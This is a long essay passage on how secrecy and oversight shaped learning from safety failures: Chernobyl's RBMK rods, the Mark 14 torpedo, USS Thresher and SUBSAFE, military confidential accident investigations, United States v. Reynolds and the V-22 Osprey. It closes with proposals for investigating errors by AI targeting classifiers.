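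To prevent the accident, the warning would also have had to be better than Cherkashov's. The commission found that his 150-rod limit could have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, even lower than on the night of the accident, so a plant could have obeyed it and still had an explosion. The commission thought that the Kurchatov Institute's wider proposals might have prevented the accident.

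A physical change would have been more reliable than a warning. Less than six weeks after the explosion, officials announced that most rods would stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers could do this by resetting the switches that stopped the rods at the top, and the new position removed nearly all the water below the graphite. Nothing in the published record suggests that the same change was impossible in 1984.

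Experts still disagree about what started the surge. Another article in Nuclear Engineering International describes the view that the slowing pumps caused water to boil at the bottom of the core, before or apart from any effect of the rods. Keeping more rods in the core would still have helped, because the rods also weakened the effect of steam on the power.

The rod effect was only one of the reactor's dangers. The designers had accepted a strong steam effect because they wanted more energy from each load of fuel. Calculations cited by the commission suggest that a large pipe break could have caused an equally serious accident. Regulation was too weak to correct these problems, and until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Explaining the 1983 tests would probably have made this accident much less likely, but the RBMK would still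 have been unsafe.

A clear page in each plant's operating instructions could have warned the operators, so publication was not necessary. Independent reviewers might have found the fault sooner if the design had been open to them, but the designers already knew about it by December 1983.

### Changes to the reactors and to international reporting

The repairs after the accident included much of what engineers had proposed before it. Plants replaced the control rods with a version that left no water at the bottom of the core, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also installed 24 rods that could enter in less than 2.5 seconds. More absorbers and richer fuel reduced the effect of steam. The minimum margin rose from 15 rods to 30, and operators got a display that showed it.

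The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected the fallout on 28 April 1986. Governments responded that September by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to report an accident promptly if the radioactive release could threaten other countries. The convention would not have covered the Ignalina result, because the test released no radioactive material.

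Less public channels suit such findings better. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries, run a system through which governments exchange detailed reports of unusual events at power plants. Only participants can read the full reports. In 1989 plant operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members share experience and inspect one another's plants in confidence. For the public, the simpler International Nuclear Event Scale rates events from 0 to 7.

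Officials disclosed more about a later accident at Leningrad, in which a fuel channel ruptured in the plant's third reactor in March 1992. By 24 March the Russian nuclear ministry had reported that a faulty valve was the cause, and the event received a public rating of Level 2, according to *Leningrad Operating History*, a page from PNNL, an American government laboratory. By contrast, Digges wrote in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that details of the 1975 accident remained classified.

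These channels still depend on governments and operators to report what they find. The IAEA's *The safety of nuclear power* (1992) explains that each country is responsible for the safety of its own reactors and that others can only advise it.

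## Two secret US submarine programmes: the Mark 14 torpedo and hull safety

The designers of the Chernobyl reactor knew about its fault, but no regulator was strong enough to make them correct it. The US Navy had a similar problem with the Mark 14, the main torpedo its submarines carried into the Second World War. Finding and fixing its faults took 21 months of war. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a hull-safety programme with a much better record. Both programmes worked largely out of public view, so secrecy alone can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

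### Three faults in one torpedo

A Mark 14 ran at a depth set by the crew, at 46 knots for up to 4,500 yards. Its Mark 6 exploder had a contact pin, which set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a hull, and a magnetic sensor, which set it off when the torpedo passed underneath one. An explosion under the keel can break a ship in two, and it avoids the armour on a warship's sides.

The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. Its depth control relied on water pressure, and the designers had moved the pressure gauge towards the tail, where the flow of water caused a false reading. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the weapon, explains why tests did not show this. The instrument that recorded depth during tests was also badly placed and had the same error, so the two readings matched. Test torpedoes carried a practice head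 that made them float at the end of a run. As the bureau added explosive to the warhead, the practice head became a worse substitute for it. Testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets and measured a different depth, but they trusted the recorder because nets hang crookedly in a current.

The magnetic sensor responded to changes in the Earth's magnetic field near a steel hull. That field varies around the world, and the bureau had done most of its tests at one magnetic latitude. In the Pacific the sensor sometimes set off the warhead up to 50 feet short of the target. Submariners thought this happened to about 10 per cent of their torpedoes, while the bureau estimated no more than 2 per cent.

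The contact pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, and the impact of a square hit pressed it so hard against its guides that it often failed to set off the charge. The Naval Submarine League, an association of submarine supporters, puts the deceleration at 500 times the force of gravity. A hit at an angle was gentler, so a perfect shot was more likely to fail than a glancing one.

While the torpedoes ran too deep, many passed too far below the target for the magnetic sensor to work, and the captain saw only a miss. Few struck a hull and tested the firing pin. Sometimes a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran underneath and the sensor set it off, so the depth error did no harm. Once crews corrected the depth, they saw more early explosions. Once they switched off the sensor, they had to rely on the pin, and more torpedoes failed to explode.

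| Fault | What exposed it | Remedy in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ran about ten feet too deep | Net trials, June 1942 | Crews set a shallower depth from August 1942 |
| Magnetic sensor fired early | Combat, after crews corrected the depth | Pacific Fleet switched it off in June 1943; submarines in the south-west Pacific followed in spring 1944 |
| Contact pin failed in square hits | Cliff and drop tests, summer 1943 | Modified pin from September 1943 |

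### Two live shots

In May 1926 the Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, fired two torpedoes with the experimental magnetic exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* treats this as a 50 per cent success and notes that the bureau later accepted the same rate before putting a new anti-aircraft fuse into production. But one success in two shots is consistent with almost any success rate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 99 per cent.

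The bureau's official history mentions only the successful shot. It adds that the bureau never again used a magnetic exploder to destroy a target before the war. The torpedoes in the 1926 test were an older model, the Mark 10, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pieces of the Past*. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), a history by the head of the Navy's history office, confirms that the Navy never tested a production torpedo against a real target before the war. Japan did so extensively, and its torpedoes were reliable.

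The Navy had some warnings. In 1938 half the torpedoes that destroyers fired in a practice off California malfunctioned, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their noses. The bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance and rough handling. In 1939 engineers at Newport reported that the magnetic exploder was going off early for no known reason. A physicist spent about a week there, found four causes, and told the bureau that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The bureau's chief ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

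### The bureau and its crews

Captains began reporting failures within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that submarines defending Luzon, in the Philippines, fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks and sank three ships. The bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor in January 1942. A staff officer there recalled that the team's leader turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards to see whether the crew would notice. The officer corrected it, and the leader found no fault with the crew's procedures, but his report still blamed the crews.

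Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, believed his captains and ran his own tests without the bureau's approval. His staff filled a practice head with calcium chloride solution to match a warhead's weight exactly. On 20 June 1942 a submarine fired the torpedo at a fishing net about 850 yards away. The crew had set it to run at 10 feet, but it cut the net at 25. The next two shots ran 8 and 11 feet too deep, according to HistoryNet. The three shots ran an average of about 11 feet too deep.

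The bureau objected that Lockwood's staff had not balanced the torpedoes correctly. Lockwood repeated the trials and got the same result, and on 1 August the bureau confirmed a ten-foot error. By the first trial, American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production.

Lockwood then took command at Pearl Harbor. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, allowed him to switch off the magnetic sensors. A month later the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced any explosions. The captain brought his last torpedo home for examination. Lockwood had live torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii until one failed to explode, then had it recovered. Its firing pin had moved, but without enough force to set off the torpedo. To confirm this, his staff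 dropped ten dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven of the exploders failed.

Ten drops are too few to establish the failure rate precisely, but with 95 per cent confidence it was at least about a third for square hits. Yet in mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor had reported more than 600 hits and only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Those figures imply that fewer than 2 per cent of the torpedoes that struck a ship were duds.

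The bureau therefore had some reason to be confident. With the same equipment, some captains hit with more than 60 per cent of their shots and others with less than 10 per cent, which suggested that skill made a large difference. But the combat reports were poor evidence. A captain looking through a periscope at night could easily mistake a dud for a miss, or an early explosion for a hit. Some captains also disabled the magnetic sensor against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. The Navy had already removed several captains for supposed incompetence or timidity, so the others had reason to fear blame, and a safety privilege is meant to reduce that fear.

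### How much of this was due to secrecy?

Secrecy did the most damage in the case of the magnetic exploder. The bureau hid its existence from the fleet until 1941 and issued a substitute, the Mark 5, which lacked only the magnetic sensor. Even the men who worked on the exploder had only a vague idea of its purpose. The Navy's practice torpedoes already ran underneath their targets, so crews could have tested the sensor hundreds of times at little extra cost if they had been allowed to use it. The bureau feared that rivals would develop countermeasures, but Britain, Germany and Italy had their own magnetic exploders before the war. *Torpedoes* concludes that security measures hid the defects from the people who made the rules.

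Secrecy explains much less of the depth error. The older Mark 10 had a contact exploder and no secret sensor, but it also ran four feet too deep. Destroyer crews complained in 1938 about mud on their torpedoes. The contact pin was not hidden from the fleet either, since the Mark 5 presumably contained the same mechanism, but nobody fired it at a hard target at full speed.

Saving money is a better but incomplete explanation for these two faults. A Mark 14 cost about $160,000 in modern money, and the U.S. Naval Undersea Museum notes that the Navy also feared using up its small stock. But the bureau protected the magnetic exploder project from the worst budget cuts and still did not test it adequately. The tests that finally explained the duds needed little more than dummy warheads, a steel plate and a crane. Admiral Blandy, who headed the bureau from 1941, told Newport that much of the work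 "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even with peacetime funds. He ordered that no torpedo device enter service without a test under conditions as close as possible to battle.

Once the war began, the main cause of delay was the bureau's refusal to believe the crews. The crews now knew about the exploder and reported its failures, but their reports went to the bureau that had designed the weapon. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie had the same conflict of interest. He had worked on the magnetic exploder as a young officer, and as Lockwood's successor in Australia he ordered his captains to keep using it for months after Nimitz banned it elsewhere. According to the official history, Christie was not satisfied with the device but feared the Navy would abandon a promising idea.

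The Navy solved the torpedo problem without publishing its results. Lockwood, Nimitz and the bureau had good reason to keep them secret, because Japanese captains could have taken more risks if they had known how often American torpedoes failed. Lockwood succeeded because he did not answer to the bureau and had submarines, torpedoes and the authority to fire them. The physicist who visited Newport in 1939 had access to the secret information and understood the problem, but he could only advise.

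### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. A test had already given the Navy reason to worry, according to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by an officer responsible for the Navy's ship design.

Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers inspected 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that this did not delay the submarine. They found that 14 per cent, or about 20 joints, were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints would have been below standard. If the 145 joints were a random sample, the likely number was between 250 and 590. Thresher went to sea without ultrasound inspection of the remaining joints.

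The Navy doesn't know exactly what happened, but it believes at least one joint burst and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to rise by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked the flow.

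### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The programme aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers draw a boundary around every structure, system and component that matters for these two aims, and SUBSAFE's rules apply to everything inside it.

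Suppose a shipyard replaces a seawater pipe within this boundary. Before work starts, a form must set out the job and the standard it has to meet. The people who authorise, do and test the work must all sign for it. Other records show that the pipe is made of the right material and the new joint passed its inspection and pressure test. Reviewers who did not do the work check these papers, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. If the papers are missing, the Navy does not count the joint as safe, however good the welder was. At Newport, by contrast, much of the knowledge needed to build torpedoes existed only in people's memories or in a foreman's notebook.

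Auditors examine a sample of the work on each new or overhauled submarine, including some installed equipment. They also visit shipyards, engineering offices and headquarters to check whether procedures are sound and people follow them. The audits are internal, although the Navy has described the system publicly.

Three separate offices then have to agree before the submarine can go on sea trials. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The safety office runs the audits. Any of them can stop certification over an unresolved problem, and they review the submarine again after the trials before it can operate without restrictions. Under such a system, the ultrasound results from Thresher would have been grounds for keeping it in port.

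### Losses before and after

| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Certified by SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1963 | 16 | None; the programme did not exist |
| After the programme began, to October 2003 | 1 (USS Scorpion) | None |

The USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. It had not received SUBSAFE certification, although the programme was almost five years old. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The loss shows the limits of a programme that covers only flooding and recovery.

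At the earlier rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years after Thresher. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. But the earlier rate includes primitive submarines from around the First World War, and better designs, navigation and training must account for some of the improvement. The comparison is evidence that SUBSAFE worked, but it doesn't show how many submarines the programme saved.

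The programme's standards slipped in the 1980s. The Navy ordered a review in 1984 and set up an independent safety and quality office the following year. Its auditors found discrepancies, and several components failed. A group of senior engineers then concluded that people had grown complacent from past success and begun to treat requirements as goals. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. The Navy corrected the problem without first losing another submarine, and it still uses the losses of Thresher and Challenger in its annual safety training. A largely closed programme can therefore benefit from another organisation's public investigation.

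### An outside judgement

The best independent assessment of SUBSAFE is in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board investigated the loss of a second space shuttle, Columbia, which broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts on board. Its report compares NASA with three organisations that handled dangerous technology well, including SUBSAFE.

The board found that the Navy rarely waived SUBSAFE's requirements, that a separate organisation verified compliance, and that the programme was fairly well protected from budget pressure. At NASA, the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and cost also controlled its engineering and safety decisions, and safety staff got much of their funding from the programmes they checked.

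NASA was much more open than the submarine force, and outsiders had repeatedly warned it about its lack of an independent safety authority. Government auditors reported in 1990 that it had no independent and effective safety organisation. An assessment team raised similar concerns in 1999, and in 2002 a task force found that no independent safety body had the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. All three warnings came before the Columbia accident, but none led NASA to give anyone inside the agency the power to stop a launch.

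The comparison is weakened by the board's purpose. It was looking for examples that NASA could copy, so it had less reason to search for faults in SUBSAFE than in the shuttle programme. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the investigators found that this was untrue in practice. The public can't easily check such claims about a submarine programme. Still, the Navy's own auditors had uncovered serious problems in the 1980s, which is better evidence of their independence than an organisation chart.

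### The closed inquiry records

The Navy's court of inquiry into the Thresher disaster produced 166 findings of fact, 55 opinions and 19 recommendations. Engineers evaluated the recommendations and incorporated them into SUBSAFE and the Navy's design and operating rules. Navy officials also testified to a congressional committee in 1963 and 1964. But by April 2020 the Navy had released to the public only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of the underlying testimony, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *USS Thresher (SSN-593) Disaster* (2020).

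James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, requested the records in April 2019. Lawfare (2020) reported that he hoped to see them before a memorial was dedicated at Arlington National Cemetery that September. He argued in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thresher Freedom of Information Act Request Yielding Results* that the Navy should have declassified them in 2013, when they were 50 years old. He sued in July 2019 after the Navy produced nothing. In February 2020 a federal judge ordered the Navy to begin releasing documents and to review 300 pages a month.

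The Navy still withheld some information to protect military systems and operations, and the privacy of the crew's families, according to Defense Media Network's *U.S. Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of Submarine USS Thresher*. Some details of a submarine's hull and operating depth may stay sensitive for decades. That could justify removing passages, but it is a poor reason to withhold almost all the testimony about a 1950s design.

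Outside experts needed the testimony because the cause is still disputed. Bruce Rule, an acoustic expert who testified at the inquiry, believes that there was no flooding before the submarine sank. Water entering at high pressure would have made a loud noise against the inside of the hull, and he found no such noise in the recordings, according to The Day's *Retired submariner hopes to shine new light on sinking of the Thresher*. If he is right, the Navy's explanation is wrong about what failed first. Inspecting pipe joints and improving the ballast system would still have made other submarines safer, so the Navy could learn a great deal without settling the question, but the families needed the evidence to judge between the two explanations.

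The Navy wrote to relatives in 2020 to promise as much disclosure as possible, but did not explicitly mention Bryant's lawsuit. One relative, a Florida resident named Shafer, said, "I want to know the truth", in The Day's *With pending release of USS Thresher records, some families hope for answers*. The first records came out on 23 September 2020, 57 years after the sinking. By May 2024 the releases were numbered up to 23, according to a list accompanying the U.S. Navy's *Thresher Court of Inquiry* (2020).

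## Confidential accident investigation in military aviation

The Navy's inquiry into the loss of Thresher had to find out how to prevent another sinking and also account for the deaths. After a serious aircraft accident, the US armed forces give these two jobs to different people. One team investigates confidentially to prevent the next accident, while another collects evidence for courts, families and the public.

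### Two investigations of one crash

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019) sets the rules for military safety investigations, whose only purpose is to prevent accidents. Investigators may promise a witness confidentiality only when they need to do so to get the witness's full cooperation, and they must make the promise explicitly and record it. Nobody may then use the statement to discipline the witness or to decide who pays damages. The safety privilege also covers the investigators' reasoning, including their drafts, their findings about the cause and their recommendations.

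A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, disciplinary action and public release. In the Air Force, an accident investigation board does this work. Members of the safety investigation may not serve on it.

Suppose a mechanic skipped an inspection after 14 hours on shift, and the aircraft crashed. He admits this to a safety investigator who has promised him confidentiality. The safety team can use the admission to recommend shorter shifts, but his commander can't use it to punish him. The team gives the accident board the wreckage, maintenance records and flight-recorder data, which are not privileged. The board then interviews the mechanic again without promising confidentiality, and if he repeats his admission, the Air Force can use it against him and release it. If the safety team discovers that a crime contributed to the crash, it must suspend its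 work, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators.

Even in the public investigation, the accident board's opinion about the cause can't serve as evidence in a civil or criminal case, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 V-22 Osprey crash.

### Who may read the findings

Anyone can read the accident board's report once the service releases it, but far fewer people can see the safety investigation. After the 2023 crash, Air Force Special Operations Command arranged for the board's president to brief the families in person before the report's release.

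| Reader | What they may see of the safety investigation | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The armed services | The report | Only for preventing accidents |
| The chairman and senior minority member of each Armed Services Committee | The parts they personally request | They read it at a briefing, keep no advance copy and may not share it with other members or staff |
| Contractors | Findings they need for a specific safety task | A non-disclosure agreement; no confidential statements unless they directly support the investigation |
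| Allied militaries and other federal agencies | Relevant findings | A reciprocal agreement; no confidential statements |
| The public | Versions without identifying details; some findings after 30 years | The service decides |

A service's safety centre prepares a public version of a report by removing the date, place, serial numbers, names and anything that came from a confidential statement. The findings and recommendations then lose their privilege. Under the Pentagon's rule, reports on accidents too well known to disguise stay closed.

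Even aircraft mechanics have had restricted access to accident findings. *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a plan to give them the full findings, causes and recommendations after they complete annual training and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The plan implies that many had been repairing aircraft without a full explanation of earlier crashes.

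### NASA's reporting system

Civil aviation has a confidential system for reporting hazards before they cause a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

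The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason to distrust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running the programme as a neutral party. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts can phone the sender for details before removing the sender's identity from the report. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake can usually avoid a penalty by showing that they filed a report within ten days.

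NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to people who can correct them, and puts the anonymous reports in a public database. It can publish far more than the Pentagon because a report about a confusing airport approach is of little use to an enemy. But the reports are voluntary, so they can't show how often a problem occurs. A rise in reports about one runway may mean the runway has become more dangerous, or just that more pilots are reporting.

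### Does confidentiality make people more candid?

A flight recorder can show that a pilot ignored a warning, but not that he had seen five false ones that month. He may not tell investigators about those if doing so could end his career. Air Force investigators therefore tell witnesses that the service won't use privileged information to punish them, as The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) explains. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1984, when it protected confidential statements to safety investigators from release under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*. Courts have also protected the investigators' analysis, because investigators might write less frankly if their work would be made public.

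Some of the best evidence comes from civil aviation. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year. In 2001 a new law promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and they filed more than 900 in the following year. The increase is too large to be chance, but the law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality can't be the only cause.

The evidence from military investigations is weaker because outsiders can't read the privileged statements. The Pentagon could test whether promising confidentiality makes witnesses more candid by comparing what the same witnesses told the safety team and the accident board. If they regularly admitted more to the safety team, the promise would be working. If their statements were nearly the same, the services could release more.

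### United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

The Air Force first relied on its own regulations about accident reports, then added that the aircraft had been on a secret mission. Its chief lawyer swore that disclosure would harm national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. His statement combined the argument for secrecy with something like the modern argument for a safety privilege. The trial judge offered to read the documents himself and decide what to protect, but the government refused to give them to him, so he treated the government's negligence as established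 and awarded damages.

In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in United States v. Reynolds, which became the foundation of the state secrets privilege. The privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the department must formally claim it after personally considering the matter. A judge decides whether the claim is justified, but should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private, if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger. None of the justices read the B-29 report. They noted that the widows could question the surviving crew instead. The widows then settled for 75 per cent of the original award.

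Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned in 2000 that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records, and she ordered the report. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details, and the rest described the negligence that had caused the accident. The Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required to reduce the danger of engine fires.

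The families asked the courts to reopen the settlement, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the judges about the report's contents. In *Herring v. United States*, a federal appeals court rejected the claim (Aldisert, 2005). To overturn such an old judgment, the families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived the court itself. The Air Force secretary had objected to disclosing the aircraft's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". The families took "its" to mean the secret equipment. The court thought it more naturally meant the aircraft, and the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. On that reading, the secretary had told the truth, because the report did describe how a B-29 worked. In 2006 the Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal.

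The ruling does not show that the report needed to be secret, and Aldisert did not have to decide whether it did. He did point out that the report named the squadron responsible and said the project needed a bomber able to fly above 20,000 feet. He doubted that anyone could tell, 50 years later, which small facts a Soviet spy would have found useful. This aggregation argument would have been easier to assess in 1950. The widows mainly needed the pages about the engine, and a judge who knew what the Soviets knew at the time could have read the report and removed the sensitive lines.

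### The Osprey's known hazards

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy have about 430, and a joint programme office manages the design. Four crashes in 2022 and 2023 killed 20 people.

In the last of these crashes, on 29 November 2023, an Air Force Osprey was flying off Japan when a sensor detected metal chips in one of its gearboxes, 49 minutes before the crash. A second warning came 23 seconds later, and a third about 12 minutes after that, when the aircraft was some ten miles from a suitable airfield. After a third warning, the crew was supposed to land "as soon as practical", but the rules let the pilot continue, and he set out across nearly 300 miles of open water. He turned towards an airport after a more serious warning. The gearbox broke up on the final approach, and all eight people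 on board died.

Brigadier General Michael Conley, who led the accident board, blamed the gearbox and the pilot's decisions. He also found that the programme office had not acted adequately on its own safety assessments of the gearbox or communicated them properly to the services. He told reporters that the office had known this kind of gearbox failure could destroy the aircraft and kill its crew, according to Michigan Public's *Osprey crash was caused by pilot's decision to keep flying* (2024). A lawyer for two of the families offered another explanation for the pilot's decisions in Task & Purpose's *An Osprey crash in Japan was due to ‘catastrophic’ gearbox failure*, saying that Osprey crews deal with faults so often that they may stop taking warnings seriously.

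After the crash, the military told crews to land as soon as practical after the first warning and as soon as possible after the second. Under that rule, the crew would have had to look for the nearest landing place more than 48 minutes before the gearbox failed. The change required no new parts and, like restarting the Patriot every few hours, was a simple precaution people could take while they waited for a repair. Three months before the crash, a Japanese Osprey had made a precautionary landing after a single warning.

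In December 2025 the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, published a review of the Osprey that traced two faults over many years. The history of each fault shows how far the programme got in learning from it.

| Step | Impurities in the gear steel | Slipping clutch |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Cracked gears from 2006 | 2010 |
| Explaining | Officials knew of the danger by 2014 | Engineers did not fully understand it for years |
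| Telling crews | Inadequate before the 2023 crash | New guidance and simulator training |
| Fixing | Cleaner steel for the whole fleet by 2033 | Limit on the part's working life from 2023; new design still in testing in December 2025 |

The clutch caused a crash that killed five Marines in June 2022, before the limit came in. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the engineers expected the cleaner steel to cut the risk from impurities by 85 per cent, but still classed the remaining risk as serious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage* describes the investigation of another cracked gear, which is the source of the 2014 date. The crew in that case landed safely in November 2024.

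Seven of the Osprey's 12 most serious accidents in four years involved parts failures that the programme office had already identified as risks, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). No system tracked whether anyone carried out the recommendations from earlier reviews of the aircraft in 2001, 2009 and 2017.

Congress's auditors reached similar conclusions the same day. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that 34 of 79 risk assessments were unresolved. Six of these concerned general dangers such as bird strikes, and half of the other 28 had been open for about nine years or more. The three services had not held a joint conference on the aircraft and its emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. They also had not routinely sent hazard and accident reports to one another's Osprey units.

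Some crews had found ways around this. A Marine officer told the auditors about "underground" sharing with other services, and an Air Force officer relied on friends in other units, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). A Navy officer said that a request to the Air Force had to pass through both services' safety centres. People are unlikely to make such a request about a hazard they don't know exists.

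The safety privilege does not explain most of this. Pentagon rules allow the services to share even privileged reports for safety purposes, and the programme office's risk assessments were engineering documents that existed before the crash. In *Osprey Aircraft*, her GAO testimony to Congress, Moldafsky (2026) listed poor communication among several causes, along with shifting budgets, difficult engineering and the lack of a regular process for checking progress. The services could share the information, but nobody was clearly responsible for making sure they did.

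Critics say the audit makes the Osprey look unusually dangerous. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) calculates that the Marine Corps version had a rate of 2.56 of the most serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours from 2015 to 2024, slightly below the Marine average of 2.67. GAO also counted the next most serious class of accident and found that the Marine Osprey rate rose from 8.58 in 2015–2022 to 13.93 in 2023–2024. Both calculations can be right, and the size of the increase is uncertain because the two services had only 18 accidents in those last two years. But even an average accident rate would not justify failing to tell crews about a known fault in their gearbox.

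The two investigations also left a gap in accountability. The public could read Conley's findings about the crash but not the older risk assessments, which outsiders learned about mainly from journalists and later reviews. Members of Congress complained in 2025 about delays in getting safety data. After the reviews came out, Amber Sax, whose husband died in the 2022 crash, said he had died because the risks were not properly assessed.

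The Pentagon accepted GAO's five recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026. NAVAIR (2025) said the aircraft remained airworthy under its current restrictions and that the services were carrying out the review's 32 recommendations. According to The Air Current, these included briefing crews every year on all open risks, which NAVAIR had already begun to do.

### Combining the services' accident data

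The Osprey's problems with sharing information were part of a wider failure. Congress created the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety after a series of crashes. Its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) counted 224 deaths, 186 lost aircraft and $11.6 billion in losses from fiscal 2013 to 2020. According to POGO, the commission found that the Army, Navy and Air Force recorded accidents in slightly different ways, which made the records hard to analyse together. If one service files a cracked gear under "maintenance" and another under "material failure", a search of either category will miss some cases.

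The Pentagon had already tried to prevent these differences with a 2011 instruction that required the services to use standard categories and send new accident data to a central system within five working days. Nine years later, the commission still found the differences large enough to recommend a joint safety council under the deputy defense secretary.

In December 2021, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create the council, and Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, established it the following June. Defense One's *Can a New Aviation Safety Office Avoid Its Predecessors’ Mistakes?* (2022) noted that an earlier safety council had not solved the problem. The new council first met on 26 August 2022, according to FlightGlobal. More than three years later, GAO found that Osprey units still did not routinely receive hazard reports from the other services. The Osprey should have been an easy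 case because the three services that fly it share a programme office, but one aircraft is too little evidence to judge the whole council.

### What could carry over to AI tests

Several people have proposed copying this system for AI, and the easiest part would be separating testimony from facts. An analyst who accepted a false alarm without looking at the picture could explain why under a promise of confidentiality. The picture, the classifier's output and the time the analyst spent on the alarm would go into a separate file for auditors and, where security allows, the public.

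Removing identifying details from reports would work less well for AI classifiers than for aircraft. An aviation safety centre can delete the date and place of an accident and still tell every mechanic which gear cracked. When a classifier fails, the terrain and season may be the main clues to the cause, so a report without them would protect the analyst but be of little use to another unit.

The largest difference is that a destroyed aircraft or a death automatically starts an investigation, but when a classifier misses a truck, the analyst sees an empty road and has no reason to investigate. Suppose one in every 200 scenes that a classifier labels "no vehicle" contains a vehicle. A unit that checks only the scenes the classifier flags as containing vehicles will never discover these misses. If it also checks 600 randomly chosen "no vehicle" scenes, it will find three misses on average and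 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An AI safety system would therefore need random checks as well as reports from users.

Testers can rerun a saved AI model on the same image as often as they like and change one condition at a time, which investigators cannot do with the last flight of a crashed Osprey. Testers can do this only if the unit kept the image, the settings and the exact version of the model. If the developer has retrained the model and deleted the old version, investigators have lost evidence comparable to an aircraft's wreckage.

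Military aviation and AI targeting also put different people at risk. Pilots and mechanics know when something has gone wrong, and pilots have a strong reason to report it because they may fly the same aircraft tomorrow. An analyst using a targeting system may be thousands of miles from the strike and never learn that the target was a school bus. Survivors know what was hit, but they have no access to a military reporting system and may not know that AI was involved. Investigators would have to look for such errors by comparing the system's records with what witnesses, hospitals and aid groups report about civilian deaths.

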